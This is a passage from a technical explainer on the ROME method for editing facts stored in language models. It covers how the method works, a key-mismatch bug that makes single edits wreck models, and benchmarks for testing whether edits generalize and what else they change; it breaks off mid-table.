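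In *compute u*, a file from a later port of the ROME code, each context also includes any words of the edit prompt that come before the subject. Words after the subject can't affect the key, because the model processes text from left to right. If the relation comes after the subject, as in "The Space Needle is located in", the key is the same whether the rest of the sentence is about location, height or architect. The edit therefore produces the same new value in all these cases, and later layers have to determine when it is relevant.

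### Finding the value

No formula gives the vector that makes the rest of the network answer "Paris", so Meng and colleagues search for it. They freeze all the weights and treat the MLP's output at the subject's last token as a free vector z. They run the model with z in place of the real output, measure how improbable "Paris" is, and adjust z by gradient descent. The loss is

loss(z) = −log P(new object | prefix + prompt) + λ · KL

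averaged over random prefixes. The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" with z in place and without it. An edit that moved the Space Needle to Paris but also turned it into a museum would change these predictions and so raise the loss. Meng and colleagues call this kind of damage essence drift.

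The published settings for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are as follows.

| Step | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Prefixes | 10 of length 5 and 10 of length 10 |
| Value | Optimizer | Adam, learning rate 0.5 |
| Value | Maximum steps | 20 |
| Value | Early stop | loss of 0.05 |
| Value | Weight decay | 0.0015 |
| Value | Weight λ of the KL term | 100 |
| Covariance | Sample | 100,000 keys from Wikipedia, snapshot of 1 May 2020 |
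| Covariance | Precision | 32-bit |

The sample for C includes every token of the chosen articles, not only subject names. C is invertible only if the sample has at least as many keys as each key has coordinates. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 coordinates, so 100,000 samples give almost 16 per coordinate. For Llama 3 70B, whose keys have 28,672 coordinates, the same sample would give only 3.5 per coordinate. The estimate would be noisier, so a larger sample is a sensible precaution.

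Available code differs from these settings in ways that affect reproduction. *compute v*, another file from the same port, adds a single offset to the MLP's output in each context and optimizes that offset, rather than replacing the output. For an object of several tokens, it gives the model all but the last of them and averages the log-probability over the whole object. It also limits the offset's length to a set multiple of the original output's length, a cap that is not in Meng and colleagues' list of settings. An undated personal tutorial, *Editing Models Using Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) Technique*, sets that multiple to 3 for GPT-2 Medium, with a weight decay of 0.5 and a KL weight of 0.0625. The decay values may not be comparable, because the port divides by the squared length of the original output. The gap between KL weights of 100 and 0.0625 is harder to explain. One tutorial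 is weak evidence of what researchers use, but it is reason enough to check a settings file before assuming that it matches the paper.

The KL term covers just one prompt and does not always preserve the nature of the subject. After an edit that made Microsoft the creator of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues found that GPT-J tended to preserve the subject's nature better than GPT-2 XL did.

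A related problem is that an edited model can give the new object as the answer to other questions about the subject. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) measured this in GPT-J, for example by asking when Microsoft was founded after an edit that made Steve Jobs its founder. On such questions, ROME raised the average probability of the new object (Steve Jobs in this example) from 0.63% to 54.15% and lowered that of the correct answer from 6.95% to 1.80%. On questions that needed a further step of reasoning, such as which college Microsoft's founder attended, the new object's probability rose from 0.27% to 41.03%.

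Zhang and colleagues attribute this to editing methods' emphasis on linking one prompt to one answer. The stopping rule probably makes it worse. A loss of 0.05 requires the new object to reach a probability of about 95%, whereas GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of only 27% on the facts that Meng and colleagues traced. The search therefore targets a value that favours "Paris" far more strongly than the model favours the correct answers to facts it already knows, and the edit supplies that value whenever the subject appears.

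Zhang and colleagues' remedy adds constraints to the search so that the edited model uses the new fact much as an unedited model uses a fact stated in its prompt. With ROME on GPT-J, this reduced the 54.15% to 10.18% and the 41.03% to 11.12%, both still far above the unedited model's figures.

### Single edits that wreck the model

To request an edit in *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, the official code repository, a user supplies a prompt with a gap where the subject goes, the subject itself, and the new object, such as "{} plays the sport of", "LeBron James" and "football". Most requests work as intended, but in a few cases a single edit ruins the model, which then repeats one word endlessly and fails at unrelated tasks.

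Researchers first noticed these disabling edits during long series of edits, when a working model suddenly collapsed. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, looked for the cause by making 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J with facts from CounterFact, restoring the model after each one. They recorded the size of each weight change and the variety of words in the edited model's output. The edits formed two clusters, one with much larger weight changes than the other.

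They could find nothing in the mathematics of ROME to explain such large changes, so they turned to the code. The derivation uses one key throughout. Write k for the average over prefixes and b for the bare key, which comes from the edit prompt with nothing in front of it. The original code computes

change = (v* − Wb)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀb)

It uses the averaged key in the row but the bare key in the gap and the denominator. The port has the same mismatch, since *compute u* averages over prefixes and *compute v* divides by a dot product with the bare key. This hardly matters when b and k are nearly equal, but when they are very different, the denominator can be close to zero, which makes the change enormous.

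In the worked example, the averaged key stays at (1, 1) and the desired change in output at (0, 2), but the bare key is now (1, −0.2). Its dot product with (0.25, 1) is only 0.05, compared with 1.25 for the averaged key. The table shows how much each version of the formula changes the output for three keys. The intended change for the subject is 2.

| Keys in the formula | Denominator | Bare key | Averaged key | Common key (1, 0) |
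|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, as in the original code | 0.05 | 2 | 50 | 10 |
| Averaged key throughout | 1.25 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Bare key throughout | 0.29 | 2 | 0.34 | 1.7 |

The mixed formula produces exactly the intended change for the bare key, which the edit prompt uses, so checking only the value retrieved for that prompt would not reveal the problem. The mixed formula disturbs every other key in the example 25 times as much as the formula with the averaged key does.

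Gupta and colleagues tested both consistent versions, which they call r-ROME (averaged key) and p-ROME (bare key). The weight changes in r-ROME were orders of magnitude smaller than in the original code, and the disabling edits disappeared. The next table gives their results for GPT-J. Efficacy is the percentage of edit prompts for which the new answer is more probable than the old one, and generalization is the same measure for paraphrases. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the true answer remains more probable than the new one.

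| 5,000 edits to GPT-J | Version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Original | 99.9 | 96.3 | 75.8 | 89.3 |
| Separate | r-ROME | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
| Separate | p-ROME | 99.9 | 97.0 | 80.0 | 91.4 |
| In sequence | Original | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| In sequence | r-ROME | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| In sequence | p-ROME | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

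When each edit starts from a fresh copy of the model, one ruined copy among hundreds barely changes the average scores. The original code therefore scores well, and its average fluency, a measure that drops when text repeats itself, was about the same as r-ROME's (622.0 against 621.7). When the edits are made in sequence to one model, the first disabling edit spoils every result after it, and the difference becomes obvious. In an earlier version of *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues say the fault went unnoticed because the first evaluations neither made many edits to the same model nor tested it on unrelated tasks.

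The improvement for separate edits may not hold in every model. In GPT-2 XL, r-ROME's combined score was 89.2, slightly below the original ROME's 89.4, and p-ROME's was 87.2. The reason to use r-ROME is therefore to avoid disasters rather than to improve the average edit. Long sequences of edits are still not safe with r-ROME. After 5,000 edits, its specificity in GPT-J was 59.5%, compared with 83.0% for the unedited GPT-J that Meng and colleagues tested on a different sample. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that performance on other tasks still declines gradually.

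### Why the subject's position matters

Inconsistent keys explain how a change can become so large, but most edits made with the same code are harmless. In *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (also known as *The Fall of ROME*), Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same fault and investigated why it causes collapse only when certain facts are edited. They compared CounterFact edits known to cause collapse with 1,000 random others. They tested for collapse using perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

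| Model | Denominator, normal edits | Denominator, collapse cases | Perplexity before editing | Highest after original ROME, collapse cases | Highest with averaged key throughout, collapse cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 68.8 | 26,085 | 70.7 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 49.0 | 25,909 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.63 | 0.01 | 33.2 | 10,575 | 33.2 |

The numerators differed much less. In the collapse cases, they were about twice as large in GPT-2 XL and smaller in Llama 2. So the small denominator produces the huge weight change.

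In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the collapse cases have a one-word subject that forms a single token at the start of the prompt, so the bare key comes from the first token of the input. Adding a prefix moves the subject, so the averaged key comes from a later position.

First tokens have unusual keys in these models. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, first-token keys lie at an average distance of 0.578 from their common centre, compared with 13.895 for later tokens, so the keys of different first tokens are almost identical. In the lowest layers they are no more tightly grouped than other keys, but they converge rapidly after layer 8. When Yang and colleagues put random text in front of the collapse prompts, the subjects' keys fell among the ordinary ones, which shows that the anomaly comes from the position rather than the particular words.

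It is less certain why the first position is special. A possible explanation is that the first token in a GPT-type model can attend only to itself, because no tokens precede it. Yang and colleagues found no such anomaly in the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can attend to every other. That fits the explanation, but the two kinds of model differ in many other ways.

They also tested whether the position embedding, the signal that marks a token's place in the text, was responsible. Giving the first token the second token's embedding reduced average perplexity after a disabling edit from 19,878 to 1,398 in GPT-2 XL, which still left the model unusable, and did not help in GPT-J or Llama 2. Giving second tokens the first token's embedding made some harmless edits disabling in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, but none in GPT-J. Position embeddings therefore only partly explain the failures in GPT-2 XL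 and Llama 2.

These findings may also explain why Gupta and colleagues, in the earlier version of *Rebuilding ROME*, saw disabling edits with CounterFact but none with ZsRE. They suggested that CounterFact's false facts, sentence format or one-word answers might be responsible. ZsRE's questions normally start with a word such as "who" or "what", so the subject is rarely the first token. Neither group directly tested whether this accounts for the difference.

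Newer models have some protection by accident. The tokenizers of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral put a special start token in front of every input, so the subject never comes first. With this token, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did not collapse on the facts that made GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse. When Yang and colleagues removed it, all three collapsed. The original formula still has the flaw, and a script that switches off special tokens can trigger it again. Anyone editing another family of models should check whether its tokenizer adds a start token.

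Even with the start token, Llama 2 collapses when edited with any of 21 of the 21,919 records in CounterFact, all of which have subjects ending in a full stop. The same records did not cause collapse in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B. Yang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but using consistent keys prevented these collapses too. These cases show that a new model, including a larger one, can have anomalous keys where nobody has thought to look.

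### When the corrected edit does not take hold

Making the keys consistent prevents the model from collapsing, but the edit can still fail. On the collapse cases, Yang and colleagues' C-ROME, which makes the same correction as r-ROME, succeeded on the edit prompt only 5.2% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 30.6% in GPT-J and 18.7% in Llama 2, compared with more than 90% in ordinary cases.

The two-dimensional example shows why. With the averaged key used throughout, the bare key received only 0.08 of an intended change of 2, because the edit is stored under a key that the bare prompt does not produce.

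To fix this, Yang and colleagues put one of the random prefixes from the editing stage in front of the prompt at test time. Success then rose to 100% in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J and to 91.3% in Llama 2. Success on paraphrases remained low, at 17% to 33%, compared with 42% to 50% for ordinary facts. The fix also requires control over the model's input, because any prompt that begins with the subject needs text added before it. A fixed introductory sentence would be a practical substitute for random text, though they did not test one.

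Using the bare key throughout, as p-ROME does, should have the opposite weakness. In the example, this choice gave the bare key its full change of 2 but the averaged key only 0.34, so the edit would work at the start of a text and mostly fail elsewhere. Storing the fact under both keys would require a second constraint and a rank-two change.

### Catching a bad edit

The first thing to check is which keys the code uses. Replacing the bare prompt's input and output in *compute v* with averages over the contexts in *compute u* corrects the port, because the gap and the denominator then use the same contexts as the row.

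The denominator is also an easy warning sign to check, because *compute v* prints it for every edit as "Division Factor". With consistent keys it is always positive, so a negative value means the keys do not match. A positive value has to be compared with the values from ordinary edits in the same model and code. Yang and colleagues report 0.04 and 9.60 for GPT-2 XL, but these are not universal thresholds, because the denominator depends on the scale of C and the port also rescales the row to length 1.

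A second check is to compare the size of the weight change with that of ordinary edits. This would catch a large change from any cause, including an extreme value vector, which the denominator would not reveal. Generating a few paragraphs about unrelated subjects then shows whether the model has started to repeat itself. These checks are easier if the editor can undo the change, so the official repository's interface returns the original weights along with the edited model.

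## Testing whether the edit took hold

An edit can leave the model undamaged but still fail to teach it the new fact. After the Space Needle edit, the model might answer "Paris" to the original prompt but "Seattle" to a reworded one, or it might answer "Paris" to every question about the tower. Different tests catch these failures, and the most widely used ones are among the easiest to pass.

### The standard scores

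Researchers usually test edits on two datasets, zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) and CounterFact. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 records from zsRE, each with a fact to insert, a paraphrase and an unrelated fact. An answer counts as correct if it is the model's top prediction. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 99.8% on the edit prompts. Accuracy on the unrelated facts was 24.2% before and after editing with ROME, and between 23.2% and 24.9% for every rival method, so this test barely detects damage to other facts.

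Earlier benchmarks also tended to insert facts to which the model already assigned a high probability. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to be harder by using false statements that are improbable before the edit. A typical record has one edit prompt, two paraphrases, ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer is true, and three prompts for generating longer text. The three main scores are efficacy, the paraphrase score (generalization) and the neighbourhood score (specificity), which were already used to compare versions of ROME. Each score only compares the probabilities of the new and old answers.

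The combined score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/efficacy + 1/paraphrase + 1/neighbourhood)

An invented record for the Space Needle shows how this works.

| Prompt | P(Paris) | P(Seattle) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt: "The Space Needle is in downtown" | 0.90 | 0.02 | success |
| Paraphrase: "To visit the Space Needle, fly to" | 0.06 | 0.02 | success |
| Paraphrase: "The Space Needle stands in the city of" | 0.30 | 0.35 | failure |
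| Ten prompts about other Seattle landmarks | lower in 8 | higher in 8 | 8 successes |

Efficacy is 100%, paraphrase 50% and neighbourhood 80%. The combined score is their harmonic mean, 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.25), or 70.6%. This is lower than the ordinary average of 76.7% because a harmonic mean gives more weight to the weakest result. For a whole dataset, the three percentages are averages over all records.

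Fluency, one of two further scores for longer text, measures how varied the wording is. It is a weighted average of the entropies of the text's two-word and three-word sequences, each computed as −Σ f log₂ f, where f is the frequency of each sequence. If the edited model wrote only "Paris Paris Paris", its fluency would be 0. A passage with 64 equally frequent two-word sequences would have a two-word entropy of 6 bits. Published values are around 620, so they are evidently 100 times the entropy in bits.

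Consistency compares what the model writes about the Space Needle with reference texts about things that really are in Paris. It turns each text into a list of word counts, weighted towards rarer words, and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists. If the model's text had weights of 3 for "Seine" and 4 for "Seattle", and the reference text contained only "Seine", the consistency would be 3/5, or 60%.

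Meng and colleagues reported these results in 2022, from 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J.

| Model | Combined | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 626.6 | 31.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 621.9 | 41.9 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 23.6 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 621.8 | 29.8 |
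| GPT-J, ROME | 91.5 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 620.1 | 43.0 |

The best alternative to ROME in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J was fine-tuning with a cap on weight changes. Its combined scores were 66.9 and 68.7, respectively, and it succeeded on fewer than half of the paraphrases in each model. Fifteen volunteers compared text from the two methods for 50 edits. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent, a loss that did not show up in the fluency score.

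These scores are easy to pass. The first paraphrase in the invented record counts as a success although "Paris" has a probability of only 6%, so the model would almost certainly write something else. Both paraphrases would fail under zsRE's stricter rule. The neighbourhood score has separate problems, which *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) examines.

### Letting the model write its own answer

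Many later papers use teacher forcing to count how many tokens of the new answer the model predicts correctly. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* explains that the tester feeds in the question together with the correct answer and reads off the model's prediction for each answer token in a single pass. If the answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model gets "Horacio" wrong, it is still given "Horacio" before it predicts "Coppola". In real use, the wrong first name would stay in the text and affect what comes next.

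Teacher forcing overstates how often a model writes the whole answer correctly, and the gap grows with the length of the answer. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of getting each token right when all the earlier ones are right. Its per-token accuracy under teacher forcing would be 90%, but it would write a five-token answer without a mistake only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such choices matter. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on the questions each model had got wrong. Each edit started from a fresh copy of the model. They tested six editing methods, using the corrected r-ROME in place of ROME. They scored each edit with the usual method from editing research and with the usual method from question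 answering, where the model writes freely after a set of instructions and another language model judges the answer.

Average success on QAEdit across methods and models fell from 95.6% to 38.9%. ROME did better than most, but its success rate still fell from 95.5% to 58.5% in Llama 2, from 84.5% to 55.5% in Mistral and from 98.7% to 69.1% in Llama 3. Some newer methods did far worse. The success rate of GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, fell from 98.3% to 1.2% in Llama 2.

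Yang and colleagues then changed the scoring one step at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama 3 8B, which produced a sequence of separate comparisons for ROME.

| Change to the test | ROME's success |
|---|---|
| Usual editing test: bare question, teacher forcing, share of matching tokens | 98.5% |
| Add task instructions before the question | 93.0% |
| Let the model write its own tokens, cut off at the length of the correct answer | 85.1% |
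| Have a language model judge the answer instead of counting tokens | 78.3% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 55.6% |

The last figure is well below the 69.1% from the full test of the same model, so the sizes of the steps are only approximate. The largest loss still comes from letting the model generate until it stops on its own, rather than from removing teacher forcing. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, or added something irrelevant or false. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one replied that "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A program that reads only the first few words could still use such answers, but a person in a chat would find them faulty. Some of the rambling may also have been present before the edit, and this comparison does not separate it from the edit's effect.

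The scoring rule also affects paraphrase results. On CounterFact, Yang and colleagues counted matching tokens and found that ROME scored only 42% to 47% on paraphrases in these three models. Meng and colleagues reported 96% to 99%, but they checked only whether the new answer was likelier than the old one, and they tested different models. Because the scoring rule affects the results, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure.

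### The right answer to the wrong question

A model that says "Paris" whenever the Space Needle comes up would pass every paraphrase test. Zhang and colleagues call this editing overfit and built a benchmark, EVOKE, to detect it. EVOKE's questions mention or imply the edited subject or relation but have a different correct answer. They found that ROME greatly raises the new object's probability on these questions.

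For questions about another property of the edit's subject, unedited GPT-J gave the correct answer a higher probability than the new object 80.35% of the time. After ROME, this fell to 6.77%. For questions about the same relation but a different subject, such as who founded Amazon after an edit about Microsoft's founder, it fell only from 84.28% to 79.64%. The edit therefore attaches the new object mainly to the subject, as expected, since the key comes from the subject's name.

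On questions that need a further step of reasoning from the new fact, the edit raised the average probability of the correct answer from 5.20% to 17.96%, but the model usually gave the new object itself a higher probability.

Some of the overfitting may come from the learning rate used in the search for the new value, which is 0.5 in ROME and usually kept by its successors. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, found that this rate produces vectors of abnormal length in Llama 3.1 8B, even when the code caps their length. Lowering the rate to 0.01 in MEMIT reduced overfitting more than Zhang and colleagues' added constraints did. ROME uses the same kind of search, so a lower rate is easy to try there too.

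### Testing the consequences

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France without a separate edit. The reversed statement, as noted earlier, needs its own edit. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* reviews earlier work that also found edits may not carry over to synonyms. Such edits seem to change what the model associates with particular tokens rather than with the thing they name.

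*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests the consequences of an edit. It covers 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions per fact. One edit gives the musician Prince an additional sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Example after the edit | Expected answer |
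|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe? | Prince |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | now includes Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? | now includes Carminowe |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, other than Carminowe? | still includes Tyka Nelson |
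| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | unchanged |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had succeeded on the basic question, and only test questions for which the model had known the relevant facts before the edit. Each model wrote up to 20 tokens, and an answer passed if the expected name appeared anywhere in them. Even with these lenient criteria, ROME in GPT-2 XL averaged 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on each kind of compositionality. Questions that used an alias for the subject were much easier, with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every setting.

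A new fact can also be put in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", without changing any weights. On the random facts, this method averaged 82.5% in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and 81.0% in GPT-NeoX, compared with 48.7% and 58.3% for ROME. These models could therefore work out many of the new fact's consequences when it was in the prompt. In a sample of 200 ROME failures in LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5% of cases, avoided answering in 45%, and produced a wrong name or unrelated text in the rest.

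ROME's average score rose with model size across six models of 345 million to 20 billion parameters, which is encouraging for even larger models. However, the six models came from different families, and the larger ones knew more of the background facts, so the models were tested on different sets of questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns of a similar effect. Between 18 and 99 of 100 edits passed the initial check, depending on the method and model, so the remaining scores were measured on different sets of edits.

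The good result for aliases does not always hold either. In a test of 100 edits about popular subjects, *SUIT* (2025) reports alias scores of 13.1% for MEMIT and 100% for AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts each change to directions in which stored keys have little component. Both methods scored zero on the second kind of compositionality.

### Questions that need two facts

*MQuAKE* (2023) focuses on multi-hop questions, which chain several facts together. According to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025), one subset has 1,000 cases each of two, three and four steps, and another has 1,868 cases based on real changes over time. Every case has three wordings of the same question. Some results count cases and others count individual questions, so the two kinds of result aren't directly comparable.

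When GPT-J was edited to reflect real changes in facts, it recalled the new facts almost perfectly with every editing method except fine-tuning. With all the methods, however, it did much worse on multi-hop questions than the unedited model had done with the old facts. Asking the model to write out its reasoning improved its multi-hop answers substantially, while inserting more facts at once made them worse.

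*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* looked for the causes by editing GPT-J at different layers. For example, if the question is which country contains the world's tallest building, an edit to the first step could make the tallest building the Eiffel Tower, so the answer should become France, while an edit to the second step could move the Burj Khalifa to Spain, so the answer should become Spain. The experiment covered 240 first-step edits and 359 second-step edits, with example questions in the prompt that encouraged the model to answer without written reasoning.

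| Edited layer | First step edited: reworded fact | First step edited: two-step question | Second step edited: reworded fact | Second step edited: two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

The study attributes the failures to three causes, one of which is "hopping too late". The model has to identify the building before it can look up the country, so the first fact must be available in an earlier layer than the second. An edit should therefore go in an early layer if the fact serves as the first step and in a late layer if it serves as the second, but an editor cannot know in advance how people will use the fact. Edits to the second step have a further handicap because the question never mentions the Burj Khalifa, the subject name from which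 ROME computes its key.

Another cause is that edits at later layers work less well when the prompt is reworded. For 500 cases, the study compared the subject's key in the original edit prompt with its key in a reworded version. The average cosine similarity fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25, and success on reworded prompts fell in parallel. This does not prove that the drop in similarity caused the drop in success, but the explanation agrees with the formula, in which the edit has less effect on a new key the less that key resembles the stored one.

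The remaining cause is overfitting. After an edit to the first step, the model often answered "Eiffel Tower" when it should have said "France". With edits at layer 5, the model made this kind of error on 29.8% of the questions it would have got right if the edited answer were ruled out, compared with 3.2% for the unedited model. The original answer also remained among the ten most likely tokens after 46% of edits, which suggests that ROME outweighs old knowledge without erasing it.

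Writing the same fact into six layers raised average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%. But it also reduced the neighbourhood score on CounterFact from 76.3% to 17.0% and fluency from 620.9 to 289.8, so it is hardly a practical remedy.

### What ought to follow from an edit

Some of these tests require an edit to have definite consequences, which a false fact often lacks. If the Space Needle is in Paris, someone may have built it there or moved it from Seattle, and Seattle may have a different tower in its place or none. The edit request does not specify which, so an answer marked wrong may still be consistent with the edit. Cohen and colleagues take their expected answers from a public database and hand-written rules, and acknowledge that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

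Ye and colleagues make a related mathematical argument that also applies to true facts. An edit fits the model to one short text, such as "The Space Needle is in Paris". Many different models assign that text the same high probability but answer other questions differently. The edit's loss function does not distinguish between these models, so which one results depends on other things, such as the edited layer, the learning rate and what the model had already learned. The same is true of any training on limited data, and models often generalize well anyway. The argument shows only that success on the edit prompt does not guarantee correct answers to other questions.

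A sensible test therefore uses only consequences that hold on any reasonable reading, such as the Space Needle's country. Several papers also propose better ways to score them. *PokeMQA* (2023) gives credit for a multi-hop answer only if every intermediate answer is also right, which excludes lucky guesses. *ChainEdit* (2025) extends the RippleEdits criteria and leaves out MQuAKE, on the grounds that it mainly tests simple chains of facts.

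Ye and colleagues propose asking multi-hop questions as a user would, in the model's normal chat format with no restriction on the reply. They use a judge model to score each reply from 0 to 5 for factuality (agreement with the new fact) and for fluency, then convert the scores to a 100-point scale. On this measure, ROME did much better than earlier work would suggest. Its factuality score was 55.0 in Llama 3.1 8B, 64.6 in Mistral 7B and 65.8 in Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 3.4 to 6.4 before editing. Fluency fell by about 8 points in Mistral and Qwen and by 20 in Llama.

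In Qwen, 56.7% of replies received full marks for factuality and 24.2% received none, so the model mostly either used the new fact or missed it. In 81.3% of the correct replies, it worked through the steps in order. This written reasoning probably explains much of the contrast with the GPT-J study, whose prompts discouraged it, because once the model has written "Burj Khalifa", the name can trigger the edit. MQuAKE's gain from written reasoning supports this explanation, although the newer models' greater capability may also contribute. Ye and colleagues argue that more capable models combine edited facts better, but four models from three families are weak evidence for a trend.

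### An order for the tests

The following tests are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. It helps to run them on the unedited model too, both with and without the new fact in the prompt. If the unedited model fails a test even with the fact in the prompt, the edit is not the problem.

1. Check that the new answer is likelier than the old one on the edit prompt. Passing shows only that the edit pushed the model in the right direction.
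2. Let the model write its answer and stop by itself. Passing shows that someone who enters the edit prompt will actually get the new answer.
3. Reword the prompt, and put instructions or other text in front of it. Passing shows that the edit does not depend on one wording.
4. Ask about the subject's other properties. If the model passes this as well as the paraphrases, it has connected the new answer to the relation and not just to the subject's name.
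5. Use aliases and descriptions of the subject. Passing shows that the edit reaches beyond the tokens of one name. Reversed statements belong here too, but a single ROME edit will usually fail on them even if it worked as designed.
6. Ask multi-hop questions and let the model reason in writing, checking the intermediate answers. Passing shows that it can recall the new fact when needed and combine it with others.
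7. Ask for direct answers to multi-hop questions, with the edited fact as the first step in some and the second in others. Passing would be good evidence that the model can use the new fact internally, without first writing it down. In GPT-J, the best single-layer ROME edits managed 28.3% and 10.0%.

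## Testing what else the edit changed

The tests so far cover the edited fact and what follows from it. An edit can pass all of them and still do harm elsewhere, because every token now goes through the changed matrix. The harm may be limited to closely related facts or extend to everything the model does. The edit may also only hide the old fact, in which case someone may be able to recover it.

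### Nearby facts

zsRE's questions about unrelated subjects are an unlikely place to find damage, because their keys rarely resemble the edited subject's. The scoring is also insensitive. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* describes a test of the unedited, instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,000 of these questions. According to a judge model, Llama's own answers agreed with the dataset's answers on only 33% of them. Under teacher forcing, its token accuracy was 40.6% on those questions and 37.6% on the rest. The model scored almost as well on facts it did not know as on facts it did, probably because the later tokens of a name are easy to guess from the earlier ones.

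CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts are a better choice because they can detect an edit that also moves Seattle's other landmarks to Paris. But none of them mentions the Space Needle, so the key under which ROME stored the edit does not occur in them.

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, tested what happens when the edited subject appears in the text. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. Once a text had mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". It also gave higher scores to related words such as "Vatican".

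CounterFact+ measures this "loud facts" problem by stating the edit in front of each neighbourhood prompt. One prompt reads "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows how often the true answer was more probable than the new object.

| Model | Usual neighbourhood prompts | With the edit stated first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, unedited | 75% | 46% |
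| GPT-2 Medium, ROME | 72% | 11% |
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| GPT-J, capped fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |

The unedited models also do worse on the new prompts, because the word "English" in a prompt makes "English" a more likely continuation even without an edit. The harm from the edit is therefore the gap between the edited and unedited model on the same prompts. For ROME in GPT-J, this gap is 4 points on the usual prompts and 30 points on the new ones. In GPT-2 XL, it grows from 2 points to 38.

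This probably happens because attention can carry the new value from the subject's last token to any later position. In a chat, the subject's name stays in the context for the rest of the conversation, so CounterFact+ is closer to real use than the original prompts are. Prompts that mention the subject but not the new object would be a useful addition because they rule out simple copying.

Larger models scored higher on CounterFact+ whether or not they had been edited. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues could not tell whether the problem would disappear in very large models.

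### Comparing whole distributions

The neighbourhood score can also miss changes because it compares only two answers. Suppose an edit changes the model's predictions about a different Seattle landmark as follows.

| Next token | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Tacoma | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Paris | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| All others | 0.34 | 0.38 |

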